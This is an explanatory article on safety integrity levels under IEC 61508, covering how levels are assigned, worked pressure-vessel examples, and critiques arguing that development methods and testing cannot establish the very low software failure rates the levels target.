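# Criticisms of Safety Integrity Levels and What They Imply for Frontier AI Safety Tiers

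## What is a safety integrity level, and what is it for?

A safety integrity level (SIL) is a grade for how dependable a safety function must be, from 1 to 4 (the most demanding). A safety function is an action that a system must perform to prevent or limit a specific accident, such as shutting a valve when the pressure in a vessel rises too high. Engineers use the levels in chemical plants, railways, machinery and other settings that rely on electronics and software for protection. The main reference is IEC 61508, a standard from the International Electrotechnical Commission. Each level has a target failure rate and a set of methods for building the system. Since 2023 some developers of large AI models have graded their safeguards in a comparable way, most explicitly Anthropic with its AI Safety Levels, and engineers' long argument over integrity levels is relevant to those policies too.

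### Safety as a matter of degree

IEC (2004), a short guide to the IEC's standard, defines safety as freedom from unacceptable risk of physical injury or damage to health. Functional safety is the part of safety that depends on a system responding correctly to its inputs. In the guide's example, a thermal sensor that cuts power to an electric motor before its windings overheat provides functional safety. Insulation that withstands the heat protects against the same hazard, but it isn't functional safety because it doesn't have to act. Integrity levels apply only to protective actions like the sensor's.

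Engineers used to classify equipment as either safe or unsafe. Redmill (2000), in *Understanding the Use, Misuse and Abuse of Safety Integrity Levels*, traces the levels partly to the decline of that practice, as engineers came to accept that risk lies on a continuum between absolute safety and certain catastrophe. How safe to make a system is an economic choice as well as a technical one, according to Abbott Risk Consulting's *Safety Intergrity within Engineering Safety Management* (2022), a guidance note for the railway industry. Making everything as safe as possible would use up money and skilled people, and the resulting system might shut itself down too often to be useful.

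A SIL is a way of stating the degree of safety that each function needs. Under IEC 61508, only dangerous failures count, meaning failures that leave people exposed to the hazard. An interlock fails dangerously if it lets a blade keep spinning under an open cover, whereas stopping the motor for no reason only interrupts production. Deciding which failures are dangerous takes analysis, because a needless action can also hurt people. Redmill gives the example of a fire protection system that releases a smothering agent into a crowded room when there is no fire.

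### Random and systematic failure

A random failure comes from physical wear or chance breakage, such as a relay sticking or a pressure sensor drifting. Records of many such parts over many years give a usable estimate of how often they fail. A systematic failure comes from a mistake in specification, design or code, and it recurs whenever the same conditions recur. All software failures are systematic because software does not wear out. Some systematic failures involve no software. Abbott Risk Consulting gives the example of a valve that people repeatedly leave in the wrong position under similar circumstances.

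Before systems relied on software, engineers commonly assumed that a reliable system was a safe one. They calculated reliability by combining the random failure rates of the components, often in a fault tree, a diagram that traces an accident back to the component failures that could cause it. Suppose a shutdown channel fails on one demand in a hundred. Two such channels, either of which can shut the plant down, will both fail on one demand in ten thousand, provided they fail independently. Redmill points out that these calculations were always open to question, because some of the component rates were estimates. They also left out design mistakes.

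Software made that omission serious. If both channels run the same program, and the program mishandles a certain pressure reading, both channels fail on that reading and the second adds no protection. The current edition of the standard, IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2010), says in Part 5 that identical redundant channels are very effective against random hardware failures but of little use against software errors. There is also no past data on a newly written program. IEC is not entirely consistent on whether systematic failure can be quantified. The introduction to Part 5 says that its probability cannot in general be quantified, while an annex says that it may be possible to estimate an average rate, with a spread that is hard to predict.

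### From the HSE guidelines to IEC 61508

Early programmable systems had problems beyond their code. The ILO Encyclopaedia (2011) lists poor workmanship in plant installation, documents that nobody had properly checked against the plant, weak maintenance procedures and doubts about staff competence. The UK's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), responded in 1987 with guidelines on programmable electronic systems. Brazendale (1995) reports that feedback on the guidelines showed demand for a generic standard, and the IEC took up the work under the number 1508. Ron Bell, of the HSE's electrical and control systems unit, chaired the IEC's working group on functional safety.

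The idea of a level dates from the HSE guidelines. *SILs and Software* (Bishop, 2005) explains that the HSE used a "level of safety integrity" as an alternative to a probability because the prevailing view was that systematic failures, especially those in software, could not be treated probabilistically. The IEC later expanded this into a scale and attached target rates of dangerous failure to it. Much of the later dispute stems from attaching these rates to a concept introduced as an alternative to probabilities.

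IEC 61508 was first published in 1998. By May 2002 it had replaced the HSE document as the basis for UK guidance on the design of safety-related systems, according to Process Engineering's *Safety standards* (2002), although the HSE had not yet amended its own text. The second edition, published in April 2010, is still current as of December 2026. Voting on its successor, IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2026), closed on 13 November 2026, and The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* gives early 2027 as its likely publication date. Among other changes, the new edition clarifies how artificial intelligence, as a class of software technology, relates to the standard's scope.

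The standard has seven parts and is not specific to any one industry. The IEC intended it both for direct use and as a basis for sector committees to write their own rules. Several sectors have their own scales, which do not always match the one in the standard.

### The four levels

IEC 61508 has two tables of levels because safety functions differ in how often they are needed. An emergency shutdown system in a chemical plant may go years without being needed. A function needed no more than once a year operates in low demand mode, and its measure is the average probability of failure on demand, the chance that it does not work when needed. For functions that are needed more often or that act all the time, like the fly-by-wire controls of an aircraft, the measure is the rate of dangerous failures per hour. The bands below come from IEC (1997), a late draft of the first edition. *Concepts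 and Requirements*, a set of university course slides by Lundteigen and Rausand, gives the same figures.

| Level | Low demand: average probability of failure on demand | High demand or continuous: dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 4 | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |
| SIL 3 | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| SIL 2 | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| SIL 1 | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |

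Each band covers a factor of ten. A SIL 2 function in low demand mode must fail on fewer than one demand in a hundred. In continuous operation, it must have fewer than one dangerous failure in about a hundred years, counting a year as 10,000 hours. The same round number explains the gap between the columns. A function that receives one demand a year and fails on one demand in a thousand lets through one accident in a thousand years, or about one in ten million hours. One failure in a thousand demands and one in ten million hours therefore sit at the same boundary in the table. The columns still measure different quantities, so subtracting a probability per demand from a rate per hour gives a meaningless answer.

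Lundteigen and Rausand describe SIL 1 and SIL 2 as typical of process shutdown functions. SIL 3 applies to last lines of defence, such as isolating an oil well or protecting a pipeline from excess pressure. They find SIL 4 mostly in functions that operate often or continuously, such as critical railway signalling.

The scale stops at 10⁻⁵ per demand and 10⁻⁹ per hour. The standard allows no lower figure for a single system, because the IEC draft treats these values as the limit of what designers can achieve in relatively complex systems "at the present time". The 2010 edition kept the limits. The standard does allow a lower figure for two or more systems together, if they are independent enough.

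### From hazard to level

Determining a safety integrity level starts with the equipment and whatever controls it. Under the IEC draft, the developer identifies the hazards, including those that arise from faults and foreseeable misuse, and works out the chain of events that could lead to each accident. The developer then estimates how likely each accident is and how bad it would be. The developer tries to remove a hazard before considering how to guard against it, because a plant that doesn't store a toxic gas, for example, doesn't need an alarm for it.

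The next step is to decide how much risk is tolerable, which is a matter of judgement rather than engineering. IEC lists the law, regulators' guidelines, industry standards, expert advice and agreements among the parties as inputs, and treats the views of the people exposed to the hazard as an important factor. Targets usually differ between employees and the public. An employee's target may cover all the risks of the job, in which case each safety function gets only a share of it. Accidents that could kill many people at once often have a stricter limit, because organisations and the public are more averse to them.

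The necessary risk reduction is the gap between the current risk and the tolerable risk. The developer divides this reduction among the available protections, which may include a mechanical relief valve or a blast wall as well as electronics. The share assigned to the electronic safety function is its integrity requirement, which the developer converts into a level using the tables. The standard also permits qualitative methods where good data are lacking. In a risk graph, for instance, the analyst picks a category for the severity of harm, how often people are present and their chance of escape, then reads off the level without calculating a rate.

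A complete requirement therefore states what the function must do and how dependably it must do it. IEC's guide gives the example of a machine whose operators lift a hinged cover to clean a rotating blade. When the cover rises by 5 mm or more, the system must cut power to the motor and apply the brake so that the blade stops within one second, and the function must meet SIL 2. The requirement applies to the whole chain of switch, circuit, motor and brake.

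### A worked example

For example, the pressure in a vessel might rise dangerously once every ten years, and without protection it would burst the vessel each time. The operator and the regulator have agreed on a tolerable rate of 5 bursts per 100,000 years. An electronic safety function, separate from the ordinary controls, is meant to shut the inlet valve when the pressure passes a limit.

In 100,000 years the pressure will rise dangerously 10,000 times. At most 5 of those events may end in a burst, so the function may fail on at most 5 demands in 10,000. As a formula:

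maximum probability of failure on demand = tolerable accident rate ÷ hazard rate = 0.00005 per year ÷ 0.1 per year = 0.0005, or 5 × 10⁻⁴.

One call in ten years is low demand, so the left-hand column of figures applies. The result lies between 10⁻⁴ and 10⁻³, so the function is SIL 3.

The level is less precise than the calculation behind it. A valve function that failed on 9 demands in 10,000 would also fall in the SIL 3 band, yet it would allow 9 bursts in 100,000 years, nearly twice the tolerable rate. A buyer who asks only for "SIL 3" therefore leaves out the specific failure rate that the calculation requires.

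The level also depends heavily on the estimate of how often the hazard arises. With the same tolerable rate, a pressure rise once a year would require a failure probability of 5 × 10⁻⁵ and SIL 4, while one every century would require only 5 × 10⁻³ and SIL 2. For this reason the IEC draft restricts what a developer may assume about the ordinary control system, whose faults are often the source of the hazard. The developer must support the assumed rate with operating experience, a recognised reliability analysis or an industry database. Unless the control system is built to the standard, the developer may not assume a rate below 10⁻⁵ dangerous failures per hour, or roughly one every eleven years. The vessel's assumed rate of once in ten years is just within that limit.

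Other protections lower the requirement. Suppose the vessel also has a mechanical relief valve that fails on one demand in ten. Only a tenth of the dangerous pressure rises then depend on the electronics, so their permissible probability of failure rises to 5 × 10⁻³ and SIL 2 is enough. This calculation holds only if the two protections fail independently. The IEC draft requires them to use different operating principles and different types of equipment, to be physically separate, and to share no maintenance procedures and no power supply whose loss could disable both. Otherwise, the developer must show by analysis that a joint failure is unlikely enough.

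### A target and a choice of methods

Once the vessel's function has a level, the developer uses that level again to determine how to build the system. Redmill draws this as a bow tie, in which the whole risk assessment narrows to a single level, which then widens into a development process. Level 1 calls for sound basic engineering, with a quality system, documented decisions, thorough testing and independent assessment. Higher levels add more rigour.

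The developer of a SIL 3 function has to show by calculation that random hardware failures stay within the band, and has to follow rules on hardware architecture, such as how many component faults a subsystem must survive. Software has no matching calculation, and the standard instead grades techniques as "recommended" or "highly recommended" at each level. Bishop cites module testing, programming standards, static analysis (checking code without running it) and formal proof. Part 1 of the standard has a table of how independent the assessors must be, and this requirement also varies with the level, according to IEC advice reproduced by Omron, a maker of automation equipment. A function has to satisfy the hardware, software and general systematic requirements together, since strength in one does not make up for weakness in another (Lundteigen and Rausand).

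Lundteigen and Rausand argue that a target failure rate is not enough on its own, because reliability measures mainly cover hardware, and real systems also fail through errors in specification, programming, installation and maintenance. A safety integrity level adds rules aimed at those errors. Redmill agrees that levels are useful but not that they are necessary. He argues that a project could go straight from the required failure rate to a set of methods, and that the level in between is a convenient shorthand.

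The standard links the target to the methods, but measurement cannot support that link. A note in the IEC draft stresses that the figures in the tables are targets, and that only hardware can be assessed against them by reliability prediction. For systematic failures, the developer must rely on qualitative techniques and judgement. The 2010 edition concedes that the probability of systematic failure cannot in general be quantified, yet the same sentence allows a developer who has met all the requirements to treat the target as achieved. Critics charge that this confuses the level's two roles.

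Lundteigen and Rausand distinguish the SIL that a risk analysis requires, the SIL that a designer claims before installation, and the SIL that operating records later confirm. In everyday usage, "SIL 3" could mean any of these. The third edition addresses part of this ambiguity by distinguishing more clearly, according to IEC, between the level that a function requires and the "systematic capability" that a developer has achieved. Systematic capability is the standard's term for confidence that a component is protected well enough against systematic failures for use at a given level.

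## Does building software to a level's rules deliver the level's failure rate?

A developer who follows every SIL 3 rule for software still does not know how often the software will fail dangerously. Critics argue that this is easy to miss because the level serves as both a target and a set of methods. Redmill reports that Hamilton and Rees (1999) warned early on about an argument that tempts practitioners: the customer required a SIL X system, I followed the standard's process for SIL X, so I have built a SIL X system.

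The customer uses "SIL X" to mean a rate of dangerous failure, but in the development process it means a list of methods, so the argument shows only that the developer used those methods. In the pressure vessel example, a team could review all its code and test every module without showing that the valve will close on at least 9,995 of 10,000 demands.

Hamilton and Rees trace the mistake to the two goals of safety engineering, building a safe system and gathering evidence that it is safe enough. In their weaker, corrected argument, the customer required SIL X and good practice called for the matching process. The developer followed that process, which produced the evidence appropriate to SIL X, and an assessment of the evidence found that the developer had kept to the process. Redmill adds that such evidence increases confidence but is usually too weak to show that the system meets its requirement.

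In the lecture notes *Safety Integrity Levels*, Johnson describes the reasoning as circular. Engineers follow a recommended process because they cannot measure the software's failure rate, but the obvious way to check whether the process succeeded is to measure that failure rate.

The false argument is close to ordinary practice. Weaver, McDermid and Kelly write in *Software Safety Arguments* that developers show software is fit for use mainly by appealing to the standards, supported by evidence such as test results. Lindsay and McDermid (1997), whom Redmill also cites, complained that standards gave little guidance on assessing whether a system had reached its level. They wanted criteria, tied to the integrity requirements, for judging how thoroughly the developer had followed the process and how thoroughly the product had been checked.

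### Labels on parts

Suppliers add to the confusion when they attach levels to parts. Redmill objected to phrases such as "a SIL 3 pump", because a level concerns dangerous failures, and which failures are dangerous depends on the plant. A pump failure may be harmless if the pump fills a storage tank, but it could kill people if the pump cools a reactor. For the same reason, Redmill warned against assuming that a system built for one SIL 2 application will suit another.

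A level also covers only one attribute of a system. Redmill describes an air traffic control system that crashed during routine testing after a momentary loss of power. Restarting and recalibrating it took about an hour, during which controllers had no radar and only an old radio link to pilots. Fast recovery mattered as much as rare failure in this system, but a SIL does not measure it. Redmill proposed that suppliers replace the label with a small safety case for each part, covering the rigour of its development, the independence of its assessors, its test results and its history of use.

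The IEC's position is similar. IEC text in Omron's *What Is A Safety Integrity Level (SIL)?* treats a level as a property of a safety function and not of a system or any part of one. Omron's *What Is Meant By A SILn System, Subsystem Or Component?* gives the phrase a narrower meaning, that the part is capable of supporting functions up to that level. A set of suitable parts may still make an unsuitable function, for instance if someone installs one of them incorrectly. The shorthand survives anyway. O’Sullivan, an engineering director writing for Engineers Ireland, gives "This PLC CPU is rated SIL3" as a typical use of the term. (A PLC is an industrial computer that runs control logic.)

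The same dispute arose in May 2025 over CTRL OS, a Linux-based operating system, after a message to a system safety mailing list announced its assessment "to SIL 3". Ladkin (2025), in *Baseline Safety Assessment for a Linux-based OS to SIL 3 /ASIL D*, replied that he could not tell what the assessment claimed. Software cannot hurt anyone until it controls something that moves or heats up, so it has no level of its own. Ladkin accepts that software can have a systematic capability, but only one inherited from a particular safety function, and a general-purpose operating system has no such function.

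The IEC's reading is more lenient, since it lets a supplier claim that a part can support functions up to a given level. A buyer would still need to know which of the operating system's services the assessors considered, because "SIL 3" does not distinguish between finishing a task on time and keeping two programs out of each other's memory.

### From faults to failure rates

Bishop argues that the level already had its two roles before the IEC added failure rates. Adding them implied that the software in a function should fail no more often than the function's target allows, and that the recommended methods would achieve this. Bishop finds no technical basis for this link between methods and failure rates. At best, it could hold on average across projects, which would not guarantee the result of any one project.

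He also objects that the software label doesn't account for how engineers arrange the system. Two shutdown channels with different software protect a plant better than one, yet the software in each still had to meet the requirements for the whole function. The 2010 edition partly answers this objection. Graydon writes in *Uncertainty and Confidence in Safety Logic* that it lets a developer combine two independent implementations at one level to reach the next level up, but knew of no evidence that the rule is valid everywhere the standard applies.

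To connect methods with failure rates, Bishop suggests counting faults. He uses a result that he and R. E. Bloomfield published in 1996:

λ ≤ Nd ÷ (eT)

Here λ is the software's failure rate after a period of testing, N is the number of faults at the start of that period, T is the length of the period in hours, d is the number of failures a fault causes before someone fixes it, and e is about 2.718. The pattern of use must stay the same throughout.

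The bound is easiest to derive when developers fix each fault after its first failure, so that d is 1. Suppose a fault causes failures at an average rate of r per hour. Testing will almost certainly expose the fault if r is high, and if r is very low the fault will probably survive testing but seldom cause failures, so the worst case is an intermediate rate. The chance that the fault survives T hours is e^(−rT), so it adds r × e^(−rT) to the expected failure rate afterwards. This contribution peaks at 1/(eT), when r equals 1/T. N faults can therefore add at most N/(eT), whatever their individual rates. If developers fix faults more slowly, the bound rises in proportion to d.

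The formula can be rearranged to give the number of dangerous faults a level can tolerate. N must be no more than e × λ × T, where λ is now the highest dangerous failure rate in the level's band. Bishop assumes that the final system is tested for 10,000 hours, a little over a year, and that every fault is fixed as soon as it is found.

| Level | Highest dangerous failure rate per hour | Dangerous faults permitted | Implied chance of no dangerous fault |
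|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 10⁻⁵ | 0.27 | 73% |
| SIL 2 | 10⁻⁶ | 0.027 | 97.3% |
| SIL 3 | 10⁻⁷ | 0.0027 | 99.7% |
| SIL 4 | 10⁻⁸ | 0.0003 | 99.97% |

All the permitted numbers are below one, and Bishop reads them as probabilities. A limit of 0.27 faults means the developer needs about a 73% chance of having no dangerous faults. Any number of harmless faults may remain. Each step up the scale requires a tenfold cut in dangerous faults for the same amount of testing, so going from SIL 1 to SIL 4 requires a thousandfold cut. Bishop thinks this partly justifies the standard's stricter requirements at higher levels, but notes that it is hard to determine how much the extra methods reduce faults.

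### A project built to SIL 1 rules

Bishop applied the bound to anonymised data from a real safety-related system whose developers followed a SIL 1-compliant process. He considered the data fairly typical of SIL 1 projects. The program had 200,000 lines of new code. The developers found 800 faults, or four per thousand lines, 25 of them dangerous.

Bishop and his colleagues estimated from the trend in fault discovery that 20 to 40 faults remained when the system entered operational testing. If the same 3% were dangerous, one or two dangerous faults remained. The final test period lasted 1,060 hours. With one dangerous fault, the formula gives a mean time between dangerous failures of at least 2.718 × 1,060, or about 2,880 hours, and with two it gives at least 1,440 hours. Both bounds are below the 100,000-hour minimum for SIL 1.

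The predicted figures fall short of that floor by a factor of 35 to 70. They are worst cases, but Bishop cites empirical arguments that the best case is no more than ten times better. A tenfold improvement would give 14,400 to 28,800 hours, still well below SIL 1.

The equipment then ran for 3,000 hours without a dangerous failure. This is weak evidence of its failure rate, because equipment that averaged 2,880 hours between dangerous failures would still have about a 35% chance of running that long without one. The record is therefore compatible with both Bishop's prediction and a system that met SIL 1. The count of all failures, dangerous or not, is more informative. Seven residual faults appeared, about one every 430 hours, against a predicted worst case of one every 72 to 144 hours. The bound was conservative by a factor of three to six, which agrees with Bishop's account of it.

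The system was still acceptable because other protections limited the harm from a dangerous failure. This is only one project, and the prediction depends on an estimate of undiscovered faults. But the developer followed the rules of the lowest level and probably missed that level's failure rate by a wide margin.

Program size helps explain the shortfall, because the number of faults grows roughly in proportion to the number of lines of code. Bishop says that good commercial practice can achieve three faults per thousand lines, which would leave 3,000 faults in a program of a million lines. The same methods therefore cannot produce the same failure rate in programs of every size. If the SIL 1 project had been only 10,000 lines long, Bishop would have expected about 0.05 dangerous faults after release, which is within the SIL 1 limit in his table.

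But that limit assumes 10,000 hours of testing. The real project had only 1,060, after which 0.05 dangerous faults would guarantee an average of about 58,000 hours. The small program would need roughly 1,840 hours of testing to guarantee SIL 1. The failure rate thus depends on the program's size and testing time as well as on the methods used to build it.

Bishop proposes a separate scale for software, defined by the number or probability of dangerous faults that remain. Developers would have to show that their methods achieve the required figure. He would also start the scale at one dangerous failure in 1,000 hours, because many legitimate safety systems need nothing better.

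### The standard's reply

The IEC can answer that its standard does not make the false argument. In the 1997 draft of the software part, the IEC notes that selecting techniques from the tables "does not guarantee by itself" the required integrity. The assessor should also consider whether the methods work well together, whether the developers fully understand them, and whether they suit the problems that arise in the project.

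Omron's *Is It Necessary To Choose Techniques And Measures From Those Recommended* likewise warns against using the software tables as checklists. It lists the application's size or complexity among the factors that should influence a developer's choice of techniques, so the standard's supporters do not overlook Bishop's point about size. A developer may omit a highly recommended technique after explaining why and getting the assessor's agreement. On this view, the recommended methods are necessary, or at least the normal route, but never sufficient.

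The standard also excludes systematic failures from the failure-rate calculation and is still taught this way. *Functional Safety* (Lundteigen, 2026), a university text revised in July 2026, requires the calculated reliability to fall within the level's range and separately requires systematic faults to have "a negligible impact".

This reply shows that the standard does not crudely infer a failure rate from a development process, but it does not fill the gap, because calling the software's contribution negligible is still a claim about its failure rate. Suppose that the hardware of the vessel's shutdown function fails on 4 demands in 10,000, and the limit for the whole function is 5. The function then meets its target only if the software fails on no more than 1 demand in 10,000, even if nobody writes that figure down.

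Ladkin (2013), in *IEC 61508 Weaknesses and Anomalies*, argues that software, with some exceptions, inherits a numerical target from the function it serves, and complains of "a culture of denial" about this. The 2010 edition of IEC 61508 also undercuts the reply, because it counts full compliance as meeting the target.

The reply does not rule out the more modest claim that stricter methods may make dangerous faults rarer, even if nobody can say by how much. If so, a SIL 3 process would still be better than a SIL 1 process. The IEC draft makes a similar claim that, all else equal, its "highly recommended" techniques are more effective against systematic faults than its "recommended" ones.

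### Should methods vary by level?

Ladkin accepts that good software methods reduce faults, but he argues that they are best practice for every system, including systems with no SIL. He therefore considers tables that prescribe more rigour at each level misleading. He would keep the levels for a narrower purpose, as one way of marking how critical a component is.

In *Issues in Safety Assurance*, a talk at a computer safety conference, Thomas (2003) goes further and calls for abolishing SILs. He points out that grading the methods makes sense only if the stronger ones reduce failures and cost too much to use everywhere. He disputes the cost assumption by citing the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra's observation that avoiding errors makes software cheaper, and projects that both cut defects and saved money. His source for those projects is a website about SPARK, a form of the Ada programming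 language designed for rigorous checking, and the website is not neutral. Thomas also believes that SILs damage safety because developers who cannot show that they have met the target failure rate turn to satisfying the standard instead.

In *The Safety Integrity Levels of IEC 61508 and a Revised Proposal*, Hennell, Woodcock and Woodward object to dropping checking techniques at lower levels. Each technique finds particular classes of fault, so dropping one can let those faults through, and Hennell and colleagues find no explanation of why they matter less at lower levels. For example, the IEC draft makes no recommendation on formal proof at SIL 1, recommends it at SIL 2 and SIL 3, and highly recommends it at SIL 4.

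A defender could reasonably reply that a SIL 1 function needs less effort because it may fail on nearly one demand in ten and so can tolerate more faults. But deciding which techniques to drop would require knowing how many failures each one prevents.

The differences in required methods between levels also don't match the differences in target failure rate. EN 50128, a European standard for railway software, prescribes the same measures for SIL 3 and SIL 4, although the target rates differ by a factor of ten. Similarly, the IEC draft's main table of techniques for verifying code gives identical recommendations at SIL 2 and SIL 3, and only a few entries differ in the more detailed tables behind it.

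Hennell and colleagues propose a scheme with a clearer rationale. Developers would check for every type of fault at SIL 2 and above, and the level would determine how many independent methods they used. The three methods are static analysis combined with formal methods, dynamic analysis (running the program on tests that exercise nearly all of its code), and statistical testing on inputs typical of real use. SIL 2 would require one of these, SIL 3 two and SIL 4 all three.

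If the three approaches were fully independent and each had a failure probability of one in a hundred, together they would have a failure probability of one in a million. Hennell and colleagues admit that they cannot yet estimate the individual probabilities and are unsure how independent the approaches are. Their choice of methods is better justified, but their scheme also lacks a clear relationship to a failure rate.

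### Data on methods and faults

Measurements could show whether higher levels produce better software. The best-known data come from aviation, where the software standard DO-178B has five levels, from A, where failure could be catastrophic, to E, where failure has no effect on safety. German and Mooney (2001), in *Air vehicle Software Static Code Analysis Lessons Learnt*, reported on static analysis of avionics code at levels A and B.

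Thomas summarised their results in his case against SILs. The analysts found one defect per 6 to 60 lines of C and one per 250 lines of SPARK. They judged about 1% of the anomalies to have safety implications. They found no significant difference between levels A and B, and Thomas concluded that the higher level's practices had not affected defect rates.

Daniels, one of the original analysts, disputes that conclusion in *Thorough Test Suite?* (2019). He says he led a team at Lloyd's Register, which carried out the analysis with another firm in about 1996. The software was for the Lockheed C-130J, a military transport aircraft, and most of the code had not yet been through DO-178B verification. The anomalies ranged from potentially catastrophic defects to spelling mistakes in documents. The worst C program had 500 anomalies per thousand lines. Its supplier had never built safety-critical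 software, and the reviewer acting for the regulator rejected the program.

Thomas, whose message Daniels quotes, replied that the published article had "certainly misled" him.

Daniels gives his account from memory more than twenty years later, and in a 2014 paper he quoted the finding about levels A and B without objection. But he worked on the analysis, and his objection is serious because the higher level's extra checks could hardly have reduced the defects in code that had not yet undergone them. The data therefore do not show whether level A verification helps. Daniels thinks they do support a comparison of programming languages, in which Ada programs had fewer anomalies than C programs on average and the single SPARK program had fewer still.

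*The Efficacy of DO-178B* (Daniels, 2014) found no public data on the defect rate that level A achieves, on differences between the five levels, or on the value of any single requirement. The safety record was still excellent. More than 22,000 certified jets were in service, and nobody had attributed the loss of an aircraft in passenger service to software failure.

This is the best evidence that rigorous development works, but it does not isolate the effect of the levels. Daniels quotes the computer scientist John Rushby, who thought DO-178B was effective but suspected that safety culture, experience and conservatism in the industry also contributed. Pilots have also compensated for failures. When a unit supplying flight data failed on a Boeing 777, the pilot disengaged the autopilot and landed normally.

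The record also suggests that much of the danger lies outside what DO-178B controls. The standard aims to ensure that software correctly implements its requirements. In most of the incidents Ladkin has collected, according to Daniels, the software did so, but the requirements specified unsafe behaviour in a situation nobody had foreseen. More rigorous coding would not have prevented such accidents. One example is the Lufthansa A320 that overran the runway at Warsaw. The two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, in 2018 and 2019, were similar. Flight control software acted on a faulty sensor reading and pushed the nose down, as its designers had specified.

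Daniels proposed an experiment to isolate the effect of the levels. One team would take an existing open-source program, such as the encryption library OpenSSL, and verify it to level D. A second team would verify the same program to level C and then do the additional work for levels B and A in turn. Comparing the defects found with the effort spent would show what each level adds. The experiment would not give a failure rate, because that also depends on how often real use triggers the remaining defects.

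## Can anyone check that a system meets its target failure rate?

If development methods cannot establish a failure rate, developers could in principle check any target by running the finished system and counting its dangerous failures. Critics object that the targets are so low that no developer can run a system for long enough to check them before people start to depend on it.

### How long a system must run

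Suppose a system fails dangerously at a constant average rate of λ per hour. The chance that it runs for T hours without such a failure is e^(−λT), which shrinks as either the rate or the running time grows. A long clean run is therefore evidence against a high failure rate. To claim with confidence C that the rate is below some limit, the tester needs a run so long that a system exactly at the limit would complete it with a probability of only 1 − C. Setting e^(−λT) equal to 1 − C and solving for λ gives the bound:

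λ < −ln(1 − C) ÷ T

The numerator is about 3.0 at 95% confidence and 4.6 at 99%. Dividing it by the highest failure rate each level permits gives the hours in the table below, which match those in Ladkin and Littlewood's *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software* (2015).

| Level | Highest permitted rate per hour | Clean hours for 95% confidence | Clean hours for 99% confidence | Years on one unit at 99% |
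|---|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 10⁻⁵ | 300,000 | 460,000 | 53 |
| SIL 2 | 10⁻⁶ | 3 million | 4.6 million | 525 |
| SIL 3 | 10⁻⁷ | 30 million | 46 million | 5,250 |
| SIL 4 | 10⁻⁸ | 300 million | 460 million | 52,500 |

These figures use the lenient end of each band. An annex to Part 7 of IEC 61508, reproduced in *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* (Daniels and Tudor, 2022), uses the strict end and so requires ten times as many hours. For SIL 1 at 95% confidence, that is 3 million hours.

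Functions that act only on demand are much easier to test. For these, the bound is on the probability of failure per demand, and T counts demands. At 99% confidence, 46 demands without a failure are enough for SIL 1, and 46,000 for SIL 4. The valve function in the pressure vessel example, which may fail on 5 demands in 10,000, would need about 9,200. A simulator that produced one realistic pressure rise a minute could finish that test in a week, and the SIL 4 test in about a month. Thomas asks why the standard gives the same level to a rarely used function that may fail once in 100,000 demands and a constantly active one that may fail once in a billion hours. One reason to separate them is that the rarely used function can be tested much faster.

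### What the bound assumes

The software must not change during the run, because a repair can introduce a new fault. Even after a successful repair, the earlier failure is still evidence against the software's reliability. Daniels and Tudor compare two programs that each ran for 10,000 hours. The first never failed, while the second failed ten times and had each defect fixed. Neither has any known defects at the end, but Daniels and Tudor would expect the second program to go on failing.

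Future use must also resemble the recorded use, and Ladkin and Littlewood insist that the mix of inputs must be identical. Some critical software stops doing its normal job when a particular combination of inputs switches it into maintenance mode. The operating record would probably not include that combination. If a new application occasionally produces it, the software will occasionally fail, even though every other input matches the record. Other dependencies are harder to foresee. In one assessment, the developer assured the assessors that a program did not depend on GPS signals. The assessors switched on a GPS jammer, and the program soon stopped working as intended.

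The bound also assumes that someone detects every failure and that the chance of failure stays constant. Daniels and Tudor consider the second assumption unwarranted for most software, because most programs keep information from one run to the next. A program that adds one to a counter each time it runs, and mishandles the counter when it overflows, might work 65,535 times in a row and then fail. A program that cannot handle 29 February could start on 1 March 2016 and run for 35,040 hours before failing. For the same reason, they deny that running a million copies for an hour is equivalent to running one copy for a million hours.

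Ladkin and Littlewood agree that the chance of failure must be constant, but argue that more software meets this condition than it might seem. Many nuclear protection systems return to the same starting state after each demand, so nothing carries over to the next one. A function that stores recent temperatures can also meet the condition if the tester treats each whole sequence of temperatures as a single input. Daniels and Tudor make an exception for a simple interlock with no memory, so the disagreement is mostly about how much real software behaves this way. Continuous control software, which has the longest tests, is the least likely to meet the condition.

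### Can other evidence replace the missing hours?

Two papers published in 1993 examined whether other kinds of evidence could shorten the test. They were prompted by strict targets such as civil aviation's, which required fewer than 10⁻⁹ catastrophic failures per hour. Aviation's target was this strict because even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a one in ten chance of at least one such failure over 30 years.

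Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, used Bayesian statistics, which treats probability as a degree of belief that evidence revises. They first considered an observer who has no opinion about the failure rate and then sees t₀ hours of clean running. For this observer, the chance of at least another t clean hours is:

t₀ ÷ (t₀ + t)

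A system that has run for some time without failure therefore has a 50% chance of running that long again without failure. After 1,000 hours without failure, the chance of another million is about one in a thousand.

An observer who already trusts the developers would be more optimistic, but Littlewood and Strigini show that when the target is very demanding and the test is short, almost all of that optimism comes from the prior belief. In one of their examples, the system must have an even chance of running for a million hours without failing, and it is tested for 1,000 hours. To conclude after the test that the chance is even, the observer must have put it at 46% beforehand, so the test raised it by only four percentage points.

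A developer's past successes could justify believing that its next system will meet its target failure rate, but only after a great many projects. If n earlier projects all met their targets, and the observer has no other information, the chance that the next one will is (n + 1) ÷ (n + 2). After eight successes out of eight, the ninth system still has a one in ten chance of missing its target. This calculation favors the developer, since it assumes that the projects are alike and that someone confirmed the earlier successes.

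Removing faults during testing also brings diminishing returns, because the faults that cause frequent failures are found early and the rest take longer and longer to find. Bishop's fault bound likewise falls only in proportion to testing time. In data that Littlewood and Strigini present from a command and control system, the estimated mean time to failure rose less than fourfold while total testing time rose almost twelvefold. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, extrapolated the trend for one experimental program to a target failure probability of 10⁻⁹ for a ten-hour flight. The developers would have to remove 23 faults, and finding the last one alone would take about 340,000 years.

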